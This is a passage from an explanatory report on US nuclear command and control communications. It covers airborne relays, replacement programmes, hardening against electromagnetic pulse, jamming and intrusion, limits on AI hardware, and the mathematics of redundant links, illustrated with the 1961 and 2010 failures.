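The slow link therefore causes the United States little delay but greatly limits how much information it can send. An emergency action message can name a strike plan because the crew already has the plan on board. It can't include the evidence for an attack or a map of which cities have been hit, and it doesn't allow a conversation with the captain about what the president intends. Anything that planners want a submerged crew to know in a war has to fit into a few lines of text or be aboard before the submarine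 leaves port. An entirely new set of targets would be much harder to send than a choice among existing ones.

### Shore stations and TACAMO aircraft

In peacetime, large shore stations broadcast to submarines on very low frequency (VLF) radio. A 20-kilohertz wave is 15 kilometres long, so even an antenna strung between masts hundreds of metres high is very short by comparison, and the station needs enormous power to compensate. Nobody can hide such a station or move it in a crisis, so planners have to assume that it may not survive an attack.

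For this reason the Navy also keeps VLF transmitters in the air, on the E-6B Mercury, a converted Boeing 707 airliner. The mission is called TACAMO, for "Take Charge and Move Out". NAVAIR's *E-6B Mercury*, a fact sheet from the command that manages naval aircraft, describes a VLF system with two trailing wire antennas. The longer one extends five miles, according to *Navy's New 'Doomsday Plane' Delayed As Watchdog Says Developmental Concerns Are Now Realities* (Trevithick, 2026). That is about half a wavelength at 20 kilohertz, and far more than the height of any mast on land. The pilots fly in tight circles so that the wire hangs down steeply, because its vertical part transmits most of the useful signal.

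The aircraft is mainly a relay. Navy budget documents that Trevithick quotes describe equipment for nearly every band from VLF up to AEHF. The crew can receive an order by satellite or HF and resend it on VLF, so the president's staff don't need their own VLF transmitter. But a submarine then depends on two links in a row. If the order can't reach the aircraft, the crew can't relay it, even if the transmitter and its five miles of wire are working.

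The crews also have to get off the ground in time. Their main base is Tinker Air Force Base in Oklahoma, and NAVAIR lists forward bases in California, Nebraska and Maryland. Spreading the aircraft out makes it harder to destroy them all on the ground. Once in the air they are hard to find, but they eventually need a tanker or an airfield, and a fresh crew. A transmitter that can stay in the air for many hours is well suited to sending a prompt retaliatory order, but less suited to supporting submarines for the weeks or months that Blair wanted them to be able to wait.

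### Command posts in the air

The E-6B has another job, known as Looking Glass. The aircraft carries a battle staff and an airborne launch control system, which can launch missiles from their silos if the underground crews cannot. The officers aboard still need a valid order from the president.

Without this backup, an attacker who destroyed a squadron's five launch centres could leave all fifty of its missiles undamaged but useless. If an aircraft is close enough to reach the missiles by radio, the attacker has to destroy the fifty silos as well, which takes many more warheads. The aircraft is therefore a cheap way to make the silo force harder to disable.

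It is less clear how well one aircraft could do both jobs at once. NAVAIR describes the E-6B as capable of TACAMO "and" Looking Glass, while Tinker Air Force Base's *E-6B Mercury Airborne Command Post* describes it as capable of "either" one "or" the other. The second wording is probably closer to how commanders would use the aircraft in a war, because a crew near the missile fields in the northern plains is well placed to launch missiles but not to send the strongest possible VLF signal to a submarine in the Pacific.

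The larger E-4B is a command post that can stand in for the Pentagon war room. According to the U.S. Air Force's *E-4B*, it has room for up to 111 people, with a conference room, a briefing room and areas for the operations and communications teams. It is also shielded against electromagnetic pulse. Trevithick notes that, unlike the E-6B, it cannot launch silo missiles from the air, so its staff would have to pass an order to the underground crews or to an E-6B.

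The Air Force fact sheet confirms that the E-4B waits on the ground, with at least one of the four on alert around the clock "at one of many bases". Cortino and Murphy's statement that one is always flying may be a holdover from the Cold War, when the Air Force kept a Looking Glass aircraft in the air continuously from 1961 to 1990. An aircraft on ground alert costs much less to run than one in the air, but its crew needs enough warning to take off.

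An E-4B can fly for 12 hours on its own fuel. With aerial refuelling it can stay up for 72 hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *E-4 National Airborne Operations Center*. After that, its passengers would need a surviving airfield or another command post.

### Replacements and delays

Much of this equipment is old. Boeing stopped making the 707 in 1991, and the Air Force received the E-4B's predecessor in the 1970s. The Pentagon is replacing nearly all the aircraft and satellites, but as of late 2026 most of the new ones are years from service.

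| Job | In use now | Replacement | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLF relay to submarines | 16 E-6Bs | E-130J Phoenix II | Navy has its first airframe, without mission equipment; production decision due April 2029 |
| Airborne control of silo missiles | The same E-6Bs | Looking Glass-Next | Early planning |
| Airborne command post for national leaders | 4 E-4Bs | E-4C | In development; service expected in the mid to late 2030s |
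| Protected satellite links | AEHF | Evolved Strategic SATCOM | First two satellites due by 2031 |
| Infrared missile warning | Space-Based Infrared System | Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared | Polar satellites due to launch in 2028 and 2030 |

The E-130J is based on the C-130J-30, a four-engine propeller transport. The Navy used an older C-130 for the same mission before the E-6 arrived in 1989. The Navy accepted the first airframe on 15 October 2026, according to Seapower Magazine's *Navy accepts first C-130J-30 for next-generation TACAMO fleet* (2026). Northrop Grumman still has to install the communications equipment, including a VLF system from Collins Aerospace.

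The C-130 is still in production and can use small airfields that an E-6B can't, so the Navy could spread the fleet more widely in a crisis. But it is slower and flies lower. If, for illustration, a jet flies at 12,000 metres and a C-130 at 8,500, the radio horizon shrinks from about 450 kilometres to 380, and the area in direct view by almost 30 per cent. This matters for UHF but much less for VLF, the link submarines depend on most, because VLF does not need a line of sight.

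Fitting everything in has proved harder. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, warned in 2025 that the new aircraft might not be available often enough to meet the Navy's requirements. In July 2026, Trevithick reported the GAO's finding that the production decision had slipped by about a year, as contractors tried to make existing equipment light enough for the smaller aircraft. The programme office replied that it was on track to replace the TACAMO capability, but the GAO said the office had given it no supporting documents and that its own analysis indicated otherwise. Cortino and Murphy's estimate that the E-130J would replace the E-6B in the late 2020s no longer looks realistic, because the Navy doesn't expect to decide on production until April 2029.

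Aviation Week's *New Report Details E-130J Tacamo Fleet Size, Costs* put the planned E-130J fleet at 31, about twice the number of E-6Bs. On 25 November 2026 the Navy awarded Northrop Grumman $1.13 billion to enlarge the test fleet (Aviation Week, *Northrop Grumman Gets $1.1B Tacamo Deal*). The money covers three test aircraft and initial spares (Singsit, 2026, *Northrop Grumman wins $1.1bn US Navy contract for E-130J test aircraft*).

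None of those aircraft will control silo missiles. The E-130J will perform only the TACAMO mission, so the Air Force has to find another aircraft for Looking Glass. It announced a meeting with industry about Looking Glass-Next in December 2025, and Congress has held back some Air Force funds until it receives a plan, according to the Congressional Research Service. One option is to put the launch equipment on the E-4C, which Sierra Nevada Corporation is building to replace the E-4B. This would avoid buying another fleet, but a small number of aircraft would then have two important jobs.

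The Navy is extending the E-6B's life until fiscal year 2038, which leaves little time to deliver Looking Glass-Next. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), major Pentagon programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a first capability. An average programme started in 2026 would therefore deliver in 2038 or later, with no margin for delay. Adapting an aircraft already in development could be faster, but the E-130J shows that moving proven equipment onto a proven aircraft can also take longer than planned.

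The satellite programmes have firmer dates. In July 2025 Space Systems Command, the Space Force's buying organisation, awarded Boeing $2.8 billion for the first two Evolved Strategic SATCOM satellites, with options for two more. They will take over AEHF's nuclear role, and later satellites will improve coverage of the Arctic. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Awards $2.4B Contract for New Nuclear Command and Control Satellites* gives 2032 as the target for a first usable service. AEHF will have to carry nuclear orders until then, by which time its oldest satellite will have been in orbit for 22 years.

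The new warning satellites come in two groups. The first will be in geosynchronous orbit, keeping pace with the Earth's rotation. Cortino and Murphy report that Lockheed Martin had delayed the first launch in this group until 2026. The second group is two satellites in polar orbits that will watch the far north. The GAO found that the polar programme was still on schedule, with launches in September 2028 and September 2030 and full service in 2032, but it listed risks from late parts and from fitting the propulsion module. It is sceptical in general of programmes that keep their final delivery dates while earlier steps slip.

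The Congressional Budget Office's ten-year estimate of $154 billion averages about $15.4 billion a year. The Pentagon's regular budget request for 2026 included $3.5 billion for space-based missile warning and tracking, $1.8 billion for the E-4C, $1.3 billion for Evolved Strategic SATCOM and $1.2 billion for TACAMO. These total $7.8 billion, about half the yearly average. The two sets of figures may not cover exactly the same programmes, but the gap suggests how much the Pentagon must also spend on smaller components and on keeping the old system working until the new one arrives.

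## Hardening against nuclear effects, jamming and intrusion

A new aircraft or satellite is useful in a nuclear war only if it keeps working after the explosions begin. Hardening means building equipment to withstand blast, electromagnetic pulse, radiation, jamming and intrusion. A link needs protection against all of these, because a cable that survives the blast is useless if the pulse burns out the receiver at its end.

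### Blast

Burying a command centre under rock is the oldest way to protect it from blast. The Cheyenne Mountain complex in Colorado, which NORAD began using in the 1960s, lies under about 600 metres of granite. It has 25-ton doors, and its buildings stand on steel springs that absorb shaking. But enemies have had sixty years to plan an attack on it. The antennas and cables that connect a buried command centre to the forces also have to reach the surface, where an attack could destroy them and leave the surviving staff unable to communicate.

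Burial also gives less protection against the electromagnetic pulse from a nearby explosion. According to the National Coordinating Center for Communications' *Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Protection and Resilience Guidelines for Critical Infrastructure and Equipment* (2019), the slower part of that pulse can penetrate a kilometre or more into the ground and drive currents of 200,000 amperes through long underground cables. During surface tests in Nevada in the 1950s and 1960s, pulses damaged equipment or cables in more than 100 cases.

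The alternative is to keep moving. A jet that flies at 800 kilometres an hour for 15 minutes could be anywhere within 200 kilometres of its base, an area of about 125,000 square kilometres, so it needs far less blast protection than a building.

*MIL-STD-464C*, a Pentagon standard on electromagnetic effects, notes that hardening ordinary ground sites against the radiation from a nearby ground burst is often not worth the money, because a bomb close enough to cause that damage would also disable the site by blast. It usually makes more sense to protect the site against distant explosions and have another site ready to take over.

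### Starfish Prime and the electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear explosion far above the atmosphere causes no blast on the ground, but it sends a burst of radio energy towards everything in line of sight. Gamma rays from the bomb knock electrons out of air molecules tens of kilometres up, and the Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, which makes them emit the burst. According to *MIL-STD-464C*, a few such explosions could expose the whole continental United States to strong fields.

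The best-known evidence comes from Starfish Prime, an American test on 9 July 1962. *The STARFISH Exo-atmospheric, High-altitude Nuclear Weapons Test* (Stassinopoulos, 2015) describes a 1.4-megaton device exploding about 400 kilometres above Johnston Island in the Pacific. Accounts of the explosion's distance from Hawaii range from 700 to 900 miles. National Geographic's *Why the US once set off a nuclear bomb in space* reports that the electromagnetic pulse disrupted radio stations in Hawaii, set off an emergency siren and put out streetlights.

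The damage was limited. Only 1 to 3 per cent of the streetlights failed, and the electric company reported no broken power lines or tripped circuit breakers. According to some accounts, telephones, radio and television worked normally throughout. Sceptics conclude that the pulse was barely strong enough to disturb an old lighting system that often failed anyway.

*Did High-Altitude EMP Cause the Hawaiian Streetlight incident?*, Vittitoe's report for Sandia National Laboratories, was written when studies of EMP predicted anything from severe destruction to no damage. Sandia's calculations showed that the pulse could have produced enough voltage to blow the fuses, but only in some strings of lights, which fits what happened. The 1962 test is therefore good evidence that a pulse can damage equipment more than 1,000 kilometres away. It is a poor guide to how much would fail today, because Hawaii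 had almost no microchips then, and *MIL-STD-464C* warns that as chips shrink, it takes less energy to burn them out.

The pulse was also far larger than physicists had predicted, according to the American Physical Society. Palmer Dyal, who led the recording of the test's magnetic field data, kept the tapes in a garage for four decades and published the results in 2006. A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere and in space, so engineers now rely on computer models, simulators and a few old measurements.

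Engineers divide the pulse into three phases.

| Phase | Duration | What picks it up | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Under a millionth of a second | Antennas, wires of any length, electronics inside buildings | Metal shielding, filters, surge arresters |
| E2 | Up to about a second | Long lines, antenna towers, trailing antennas on aircraft and submarines | Filters, surge arresters |
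| E3 | Up to several minutes | Power lines and long cables, including undersea cables | Power generated on site |

The long wires that let TACAMO aircraft reach submarines are also good at collecting electromagnetic pulse. *MIL-STD-464C* gives currents of hundreds to thousands of amperes for VLF and HF antennas. The protective device has to divert that surge and still let the faint incoming signal through to the receiver.

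### Shielding a building

The usual way to protect a ground station is to put its electronics inside a sealed metal enclosure. Engineers measure the shielding effectiveness, SE, in decibels, by comparing the electric field outside (E₁) with the field inside (E₂):

SE = 20 × log₁₀(E₁ / E₂)

The Department of Defense's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Protection for Ground-Based C4I Facilities* (1998) requires at least 80 decibels of attenuation at 1 gigahertz where pipes and air ducts pass through the shield. At 80 decibels, the field outside is 10,000 times as strong as the field inside. *MIL-STD-464C* gives an unclassified peak of 50,000 volts per metre for the E1 pulse. An 80-decibel shield would reduce that to 5 volts per metre, and manufacturers commonly test ordinary electronics at 3 to 10.

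This is a rough estimate because the pulse contains many frequencies, and a shield blocks some better than others. The 50,000-volt figure is also for rough calculations only, since designers of military systems have to use classified values. If the true peak were twice as high, the field inside would be 10 volts per metre.

A single unprotected wire can defeat these protections by picking up the pulse outside and carrying it in. The Department of Defense requires engineers to inject a 2,500-ampere pulse into each incoming commercial power line and check that no more than 10 amperes get through. The limit for most data lines is a tenth of an ampere. Builders meet these limits with a surge arrester, which diverts high voltages to the ground, and a filter, which blocks frequencies the line doesn't need. Metal-free optical fibre needs neither, because it doesn't conduct electricity.

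Air and water enter through metal tubes too narrow for the pulse's radio waves to pass. By the standard formula, a tube 10 centimetres wide and 40 centimetres long weakens a 1-gigahertz wave by about 80 decibels. People enter through two shielded doors with an interlock that keeps at least one shut. The building also needs its own hardened generators, since E3 could bring down the public grid.

The National Coordinating Center for Communications recommends 80 decibels of protection for missions that can tolerate only seconds of interruption, such as nuclear command and presidential conferences. It expects this to add 1 to 5 per cent to the cost of a new system if designers plan for it from the start.

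### How a shield is tested, and how it fails

Engineers cannot set off a nuclear weapon to check a building, so they test it piece by piece. Under the Department of Defense standard, they divide the shield into squares about three metres wide, place a transmitter on one side of the shield and a receiver on the other, and step through frequencies from 10 kilohertz to 1 gigahertz. They inject surges into the incoming lines, first to check the protective devices and again while the station is running. For equipment that needs extra protection, such as an antenna outside the shield, they multiply the estimated current by ten to allow for uncertainty.

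These tests cover one building at a time. The standard assumes that someone else will provide hardened links between sites, so two stations could both pass even if the cable between them would fail.

A shield can also stop working without anyone noticing, because the equipment inside runs normally without it. A technician might run a new cable through the wall, replace a surge arrester with an ordinary part, or let a door seal corrode. The Pentagon therefore requires labels on critical parts, a review of proposed changes and a new test wherever someone has cut into the shield. Stations must also repeat their hardness tests at least every seven years. The Pentagon revised the standard in 2021, according to the retailer Standards.ie, and the summary in GlobalSpec's catalogue still includes periodic retesting.

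Many small repairs can accumulate in seven years. *MIL-STD-464C* describes a similar failure after lightning struck a military aircraft. Maintenance crews spent more than 800 working hours repairing the electrical system, but nobody inspected the lightning protection. Months later, someone found that the strike had nearly torn away one of the protection system's cables.

### Radiation in orbit

Starfish Prime did more lasting harm in space than in Hawaii. The explosion filled part of the Earth's magnetic field with fast electrons, and seven satellites failed within months, mainly because the radiation damaged their solar cells. Stassinopoulos reports that Telstar, a communications satellite launched the day after the test, received about 100 times the radiation its designers had expected.

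In a chip, this kind of dose builds up electric charge in the insulating layers until the transistors no longer switch properly. A single particle can also flip a stored bit, and the gamma flash from a nearer explosion can send current through the whole chip at once. Manufacturers use special materials and circuit layouts to limit the damage. Designers can also have the system run three copies of a calculation and accept the majority answer, or cut the power briefly when a detector senses the flash.

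A satellite's vulnerability also depends on its orbit. The Starfish electrons collected in the inner part of the Earth's radiation belts, far below the AEHF satellites at about 36,000 kilometres. A satellite in low orbit would be in much greater danger, and the National Coordinating Center for Communications advises organisations that need protection against EMP to avoid low-orbit services. Yet the Congressional Research Service reports that the Pentagon wants to put its later missile-warning satellites in low and medium orbits, in large numbers. An enemy would find it hard to shoot down hundreds of satellites one at a time, but one nuclear explosion could slowly disable many of them. The same briefing mentions American concern that Russia is developing a nuclear weapon for use in space.

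### Blackout and scintillation

Even if all the equipment survives, the signal may not get through. A high-altitude explosion strips electrons from atoms in the upper atmosphere, and these electrons absorb radio energy. Engineers call this loss of signal "blackout". The loss in decibels is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the frequency, so a disturbed region that weakens a 10-megahertz HF signal by 90 decibels, enough to block it, would weaken a 300-megahertz UHF signal by only 0.1 decibels.

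The National Coordinating Center for Communications estimates that HF disruption could last from minutes to hours and extend for hundreds or thousands of miles. It expects UHF disruption to last from seconds to a few minutes and affect a smaller area. VLF signals would change in strength and timing for minutes to hours. That could delay an order to a submarine, but the sender can keep repeating it.

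A nuclear explosion also causes scintillation in satellite signals, the radio equivalent of a star twinkling. The explosion leaves the upper atmosphere uneven, so parts of the signal take slightly different paths and alternately reinforce and cancel one another. As a result, the received signal fades in and out, often many times a minute.

Designers deal with these fades by adding error-correcting bits and sending the bits out of order. Suppose a message of 1,200 bits consists of 80 blocks of 15, and the code can repair one wrong bit in each block. At 75 bits per second, a one-second fade could wipe out 75 bits in a row, or five whole blocks. If the transmitter instead sends the first bit of every block, then the second bit of every block, and so on, those 75 lost bits come from 75 different blocks, and the receiver can repair all of them. This method adds delay because the receiver has to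 collect most of the message before it can read any of it.

### Jamming

A jammer tries to bury a signal in noise. The main defence is to spread the signal over a much wider band than it needs, usually by jumping between frequencies in a pattern that only the sender and receiver know. A jammer who can't predict the next frequency has to cover the whole band, and so puts little power into any one part of it. The advantage, called processing gain, is roughly the width of the band, W, divided by the data rate, R:

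G = W / R

Military satellites such as AEHF receive signals from the ground in a band 2 gigahertz wide. A link that uses the whole band to send 75 bits per second has a gain of about 27 million. At AEHF's top speed of 8.2 million bits per second, the gain is only about 240.

Narrow beams also help against jamming. A dish one metre wide produces a beam about half a degree across at 44 gigahertz, so a satellite using one could receive the sender's signal while picking up little from a jammer a few hundred kilometres away from the sender. At 300 megahertz the beam from the same dish would be about 70 degrees across. Some antennas can also create a blind spot in the jammer's direction. Heavy rain, however, weakens signals at frequencies as high as 44 gigahertz.

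VLF has too little bandwidth to gain much from spreading the signal, but a distant jammer, like the transmitter itself, would need an enormous antenna and a great deal of power.

### Intrusion

An intruder may do more harm with one false message or changed setting than a jammer could with a powerful transmitter. The simplest defence is to isolate the system from outside networks, or to connect it only through a device that lets data through in one direction. But engineers still bring in updates, spare parts and maintenance laptops, so isolation is never complete. Encryption keeps an outsider from reading messages and authentication codes expose forged ones, but neither can stop someone from delaying or deleting a message. Buyers also have to know who made each chip and wrote each program, because these defences don't keep out a flaw that a supplier has built in.

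Matteucci (2021), in *Protecting Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Below the Threshold of Armed Conflict*, argues that the United States should assume intruders will get into its NC3 systems. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review suggested that a severe non-nuclear attack on NC3 might lead to a nuclear response. Matteucci doubts that this threat would deter smaller intrusions, which may go unnoticed for a long time and whose perpetrators can hide. She recommends permanent teams that attack the system to find its weaknesses, a chief engineer for all of NC3 and, if money is short, concentrating protection on a "thin line" of the most vital parts. Her case against relying on threats is convincing, since a country can't credibly threaten nuclear war over an intrusion it can't trace.

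Congress requires some of this checking. Section 499 of Title 10 of the US Code requires the heads of Strategic Command and Cyber Command to jointly assess each year how well NC3 would withstand cyberattacks. The Congressional Research Service lists two further requirements. The defence act for 2022 required an independent review of nuclear weapons, NC3 and the warning system for cyber and other risks that could lead to unauthorised or accidental use. The act for 2024 required the Pentagon to develop a "threat-driven cyber defense construct", meaning a defence built around what likely attackers can do.

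The detailed results are secret, so outsiders can't judge how well the system did. Cyber protection is also harder to measure than shielding. Engineers can measure 80 decibels of shielding with a transmitter and a receiver, but no instrument can show that a program has no undiscovered flaws. In 2021 Matteucci found that the Pentagon was only beginning to recognise that it needed standards for surviving cyberattacks.

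### Old equipment and new

Most NC3 subsystems predate the internet, according to Matteucci, and many of the older parts are analogue. This gives intruders fewer ways in. The best-known example is the Strategic Automated Command and Control System, which carries messages to nuclear forces. In 2016 it still ran on a 1970s IBM computer with eight-inch floppy disks, and the Air Force replaced the disks only in 2019. The computer was digital, so its protection came from its isolation and the obscurity of its software.

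That protection gets more expensive every year as manufacturers stop making parts and the technicians who can repair circuit boards by hand retire. Old equipment may also lack modern encryption because its designers assumed no adversary would reach it.

Digital replacements are faster and easier to repair, but Hays warns that they bring new weaknesses in cyberspace, the radio spectrum and the supply chain. Cortino and Murphy add that the Pentagon is moving towards internet-like networks that it may not have tested under all wartime conditions. Some old equipment must still be replaced, because equipment that nobody can repair will eventually fail. But each new connection gives engineers another path to defend, so the simplest links, which carry only short orders, should have as few connections as possible.

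### Hardware for AI

Hardening limits AI most severely in space. The RAD750, a radiation-hardened processor aboard NASA's Perseverance rover, runs at up to 200 megahertz and is based on a desktop chip from 1997. In 2022 NASA chose Microchip to develop a successor with at least 100 times the computing power of existing space processors. Microchip lists the new chip's speed as about 2 trillion simple operations per second. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip released in 2022, performs about 2,000 trillion. A satellite with a hardened processor could run a small program that detects missile launches in infrared images, but not a large language model.

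Ordinary chips can work in orbit for a time. The start-up Starcloud launched an H100 in November 2025. But normal space radiation is much easier to survive than a radiation belt like the one Starfish Prime created.

On the ground, the processor gap matters much less, because the Department of Defense standard allows ordinary equipment inside the shield. Power and cooling are harder to provide. The National Coordinating Center for Communications recommends a minimum reserve of 30 days for the most critical sites. A server with eight H100s uses about 10 kilowatts, so running it for that long would take roughly 2,000 litres of diesel. A 100-megawatt data centre would need about 20 million litres. It would also have to remove its heat through a shield whose design goal is fewer than 20 openings for pipes and fewer than ten for air.

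Commercial data centres are not built to this standard, and most depend on the public grid and ordinary cables. A headquarters that uses a model hosted there could lose access to it in the first minutes of an attack, while its own radios still work. Staff who had used the model every day to sort reports or draft messages would then have to do that work by hand, just when they were busiest.

A smaller model on a server inside the command post would avoid that dependence, but an electromagnetic pulse could still disrupt it. The most common effect of a pulse is a temporary malfunction, and *MIL-STD-464C* notes that reloading software afterwards may take minutes. In Blair's timetable the president has only seven minutes to decide, so the staff would need to be able to work without the model while it restarts.

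## Redundancy and how to count independent paths

The Pentagon war room sends a launch order over several links at once and counts on at least one of them to work. How safe that is depends on whether the links fail separately or together. Let q₁, q₂ and so on up to qₙ be the chances that each of n links fails. If the failures are independent, so that losing one link makes losing another no more likely, the chance of losing all of them is the product of those numbers. The chance that at least one link works is therefore:

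P = 1 − (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

If five links each have an even chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 0.969. A sixth link would halve the remaining risk, and a seventh would halve it again. RAND engineer Paul Baran wrote in *On Distributed Communications Networks* (1962) that the risk falls exponentially only if whatever disturbs the network strikes each added part independently.

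### What a shared risk costs

A common-cause failure is one event, or one shared part, that disables several supposedly separate paths at once. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of an event that disables all five links. The chance that at least one link works is then 0.969 only in the other 90 per cent of cases, so the overall chance drops to 0.9 × 0.969, or 0.872.

The last column of the table shows how many fully independent links, each with an even chance of surviving, would do equally well.

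| Arrangement | Chance that at least one link works | Equivalent number of independent links |
|---|---|---|
| Five links, no shared risk | 0.969 | 5 |
| Five links, 10% shared risk | 0.872 | 3.0 |
| Ten links, 10% shared risk | 0.899 | 3.3 |
| Five links, 5% shared risk | 0.920 | 3.6 |

Doubling the number of links barely helps, because the probability that at least one works cannot exceed 0.9 while the shared risk stays at 10 per cent. Halving the shared risk helps more than adding a thousand radios. A planner with a little money left may therefore gain more from buying a second power supply or moving a cable than from buying another transmitter.

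The calculation covers one receiver, but a president has to reach many. Suppose submarines, silos and bombers each have five links of their own, and the same 10 per cent event would cut them all. All three forces then receive the order about 82 per cent of the time, none does 10 per cent of the time, and only some do the remaining 8 per cent. Cold War planners worried about that last outcome too. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Communication Disruption Attacks on NC3*, they feared that a Soviet attack on Washington, the telephone network and the power grid would limit the United States to a "ragged" response, weaker than an undamaged force could deliver.

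### One relay station in Colorado

On 24 November 1961, Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles, lost all its lines to NORAD and to the new missile-warning radar at Thule in Greenland at the same moment. Officers at SAC's headquarters in Nebraska believed that the lines followed separate routes, so an accident seemed very unlikely to have cut them all, and the other explanation was that a Soviet attack had begun.

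SAC ordered its alert crews to get ready, and bomber crews around the country started their engines. But SAC also had a B-52 circling near Thule. Its crew radioed the base and reported that the base was still there, and SAC stood the bombers down within minutes. Investigators later found that a motor had overheated at a single relay station in Colorado that all the lines passed through. In *Command and Control* (2013), a history of nuclear accidents, the journalist Eric Schlosser writes that AT&T had assured the Air Force that the circuits had backups.

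The officers reasoned sensibly but wrongly assumed that the lines were independent. If four lines fail independently and each is out for one hour in a thousand, all four will be out together for about one hour in a trillion, and war is a much more likely explanation. If they all depend on a relay station that is out for one hour in 100,000, an accidental blackout is ten million times more likely than the officers would think. Overcounting independent paths weakens a network and makes an ordinary fault look like an attack.

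A theorem proved by the mathematician Karl Menger in 1927 gives a strict way to count independent paths. For two points not joined by a direct line, the largest number of routes that can connect them without sharing an intermediate station equals the smallest number of stations whose loss would disconnect them. The loss of one station in Colorado cut all the lines SAC rented, so they counted as one path, however many there were. The B-52's radio was a second path because it didn't use that station.

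Engineers can extend the same count to anything a link needs to work, including electricity, cooling, encryption keys, software and repair crews. They list what each link depends on and look for the smallest set of losses that would stop every link. Completing the list is the hard part, since AT&T's customers couldn't see where the circuits ran.

### Baran's grid

Baran had been briefing Air Force audiences on an alternative since the summer of 1961, a few months before the Colorado failure. In a centralised network, messages pass through a hub, so destroying the hub cuts everyone off. *On Distributed Communications* (Baran, 1964) proposed a grid in which each station is linked to several neighbours and can forward a message by any remaining route.

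To test the idea, he modelled 324 stations in an 18-by-18 grid, each equally likely to be destroyed. He then measured the share of the original stations that survived and were still connected to the largest surviving group. This measure was deliberately strict because it counted smaller surviving groups as lost even if the stations in them could still communicate with one another.

Baran described each network by its "redundancy level", the ratio of its links to the fewest that could join all the stations. Level one needs about one link per station. Because every link joins two stations, level three gives a typical station six neighbours, and level four gives it eight. He found that level three was enough to withstand very heavy attacks with hardly any loss beyond the destroyed stations, and levels above four added little.

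Part of the reason is that a surviving station is isolated only if all its neighbours are gone. If an attack destroys 40 per cent of the stations at random, a station with two neighbours will lose both 16 per cent of the time, but a station with six will lose them all only 0.4 per cent of the time. A seventh or eighth neighbour therefore removes little further risk. However, once an attack destroys more than a certain share of the stations, the survivors split into separate groups, and the largest group shrinks quickly.

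The links could be cheap. In one set of runs, the network performed almost as well with its links out of order half the time, as long as the stations were intact. An attacker who wanted to split a network by cutting 32 links, using weapons that each had an even chance of success, would need 288 weapons to be at least 90 per cent sure of cutting them all. That is nine weapons per link.

Baran also compared the grid with the more common practice of choosing a few separate routes in advance. He gave each pair of stations three routes that shared nothing, and these did markedly worse than the grid. If each route passes through ten stations and each station has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, one route survives intact only 11 per cent of the time, and at least one of the three survives 29 per cent of the time. A grid can join the surviving pieces of all three routes into a new one. It does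 better because it sets the path after the damage, based on which stations are left.

His results are limited because the simulation destroyed stations independently of one another and assumed that every surviving station could switch messages perfectly. In a real grid, the switches may all run the same program, as AT&T's long-distance exchanges did in January 1990, when a programming error caused failures to spread from one exchange to the next and disrupted the network for about nine hours. The network had plenty of alternative routes, but the same fault affected all of them.

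### Fifty missiles in Wyoming

The missile force had a similar failure on 23 October 2010, when one squadron's underground crews at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with all fifty of their missiles for about 45 minutes. Those missiles made up a ninth of the country's land-based force.

Any of the squadron's five launch centres can monitor all fifty missiles. The centres take turns transmitting over a shared network. Marc Ambinder reported in *The Atlantic* that week that a computer in one centre had begun transmitting out of turn, causing more and more missiles to return error messages. The crews tried the usual quick fixes, then took all five centres off the network and restarted them one at a time. Investigators traced the fault to a badly installed circuit card.

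The Air Force said it could still have launched the missiles by radio from an E-6B. But unless an E-6B was already flying nearby, the plane would have needed time to take off and come within radio range. That made it a better fallback for a launch after an attack than for one within Blair's thirty minutes. The other 400 land-based missiles, the submarines and the bombers were unaffected.

Blair also saw a danger on the "never" side of the always/never requirement. He later wrote that during the outage the crews could not have fired the missiles on the president's orders, but they also could not have seen whether someone else was trying to launch them.

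In 1961 the lines shared a relay station that SAC didn't know about. In the 2010 failure, the designers had connected the launch centres on purpose so that any crew could take over from another, but the connection also let one faulty computer disturb the other four. The squadron therefore had five separate centres against an attack on the buildings, but only one, plus the aircraft, against a fault on the shared network.

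### Different links or more of the same

Duplicate links protect well against random faults, such as a worn-out part, and against weapons that destroy one site at a time, but poorly against anything that affects every copy. Diversity means using links that differ from one another, which makes a single cause less likely to stop them all.

| What differs | What it helps against | What the links may still share |
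|---|---|---|
| Physics, such as cable, VLF and satellite | Jamming of one band, a disturbed atmosphere | The command post that writes the message |
| Place | Blast, fire, a cut cable | A power grid or control software |
| Supplier | Design errors, bad batches, built-in flaws | Chips or code from the same subcontractor |

Differences between suppliers are the hardest to verify. In an experiment published in 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system from the same specification. They ran each version a million times. Several versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have with independent errors, partly because programmers working separately found the same parts of the problem difficult. Buying from two companies therefore reduces the shared risk but does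 not remove it.

*Modernizing space-based nuclear command, control, and communications* (Hays and Mineiro, 2024) quotes General Chance Saltzman, the head of the Space Force, asking how many satellites an enemy would have to shoot down if nuclear command were spread across 400 of them. The argument is strong for missiles aimed at single satellites. But the 400 satellites are not fully independent paths, because a radiation belt like the one Starfish Prime created could disable many of them together. The Atlantic Council therefore advises against using large low-orbit fleets for NC3 unless they can be made to withstand a nuclear attack.

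Diversity makes the system harder to maintain, because each type of link needs its own spares, training and tests. Cortino and Murphy observe that the redundancy added late in the Cold War made the system more resilient but also more complicated. Additional links also give an intruder more ways in. If each link independently had a 1 per cent chance of letting through a false message, five links would have a 4.9 per cent chance of letting through at least one. Authentication codes reduce that danger on every link, but they are also a shared part, so if the war room sends the wrong code, the message will be useless on all five links.

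### Minimum essential links

Nobody can afford to protect 250 components against everything, so planners pick a small set of survivable links to carry an order when the rest have failed. The American set is the Minimum Essential Emergency Communications Network, roughly the "thin line" that Matteucci wanted to protect first if money was short.

The idea is as old as Baran's work. *Nuclear survivability* (Bellovin, 2005), a post to a network engineers' mailing list, quotes Willis Ware, one of RAND's managers when Baran did the work. Ware recalled that the aim was a minimal one-way link to "get out the go-code", rather than a system that could fully support the forces in peace and war. Bellovin adds that Baran's view was somewhat different. The two aims lead to very different designs, because a one-way order needs a few lines of text, while directing a war needs replies from the forces.

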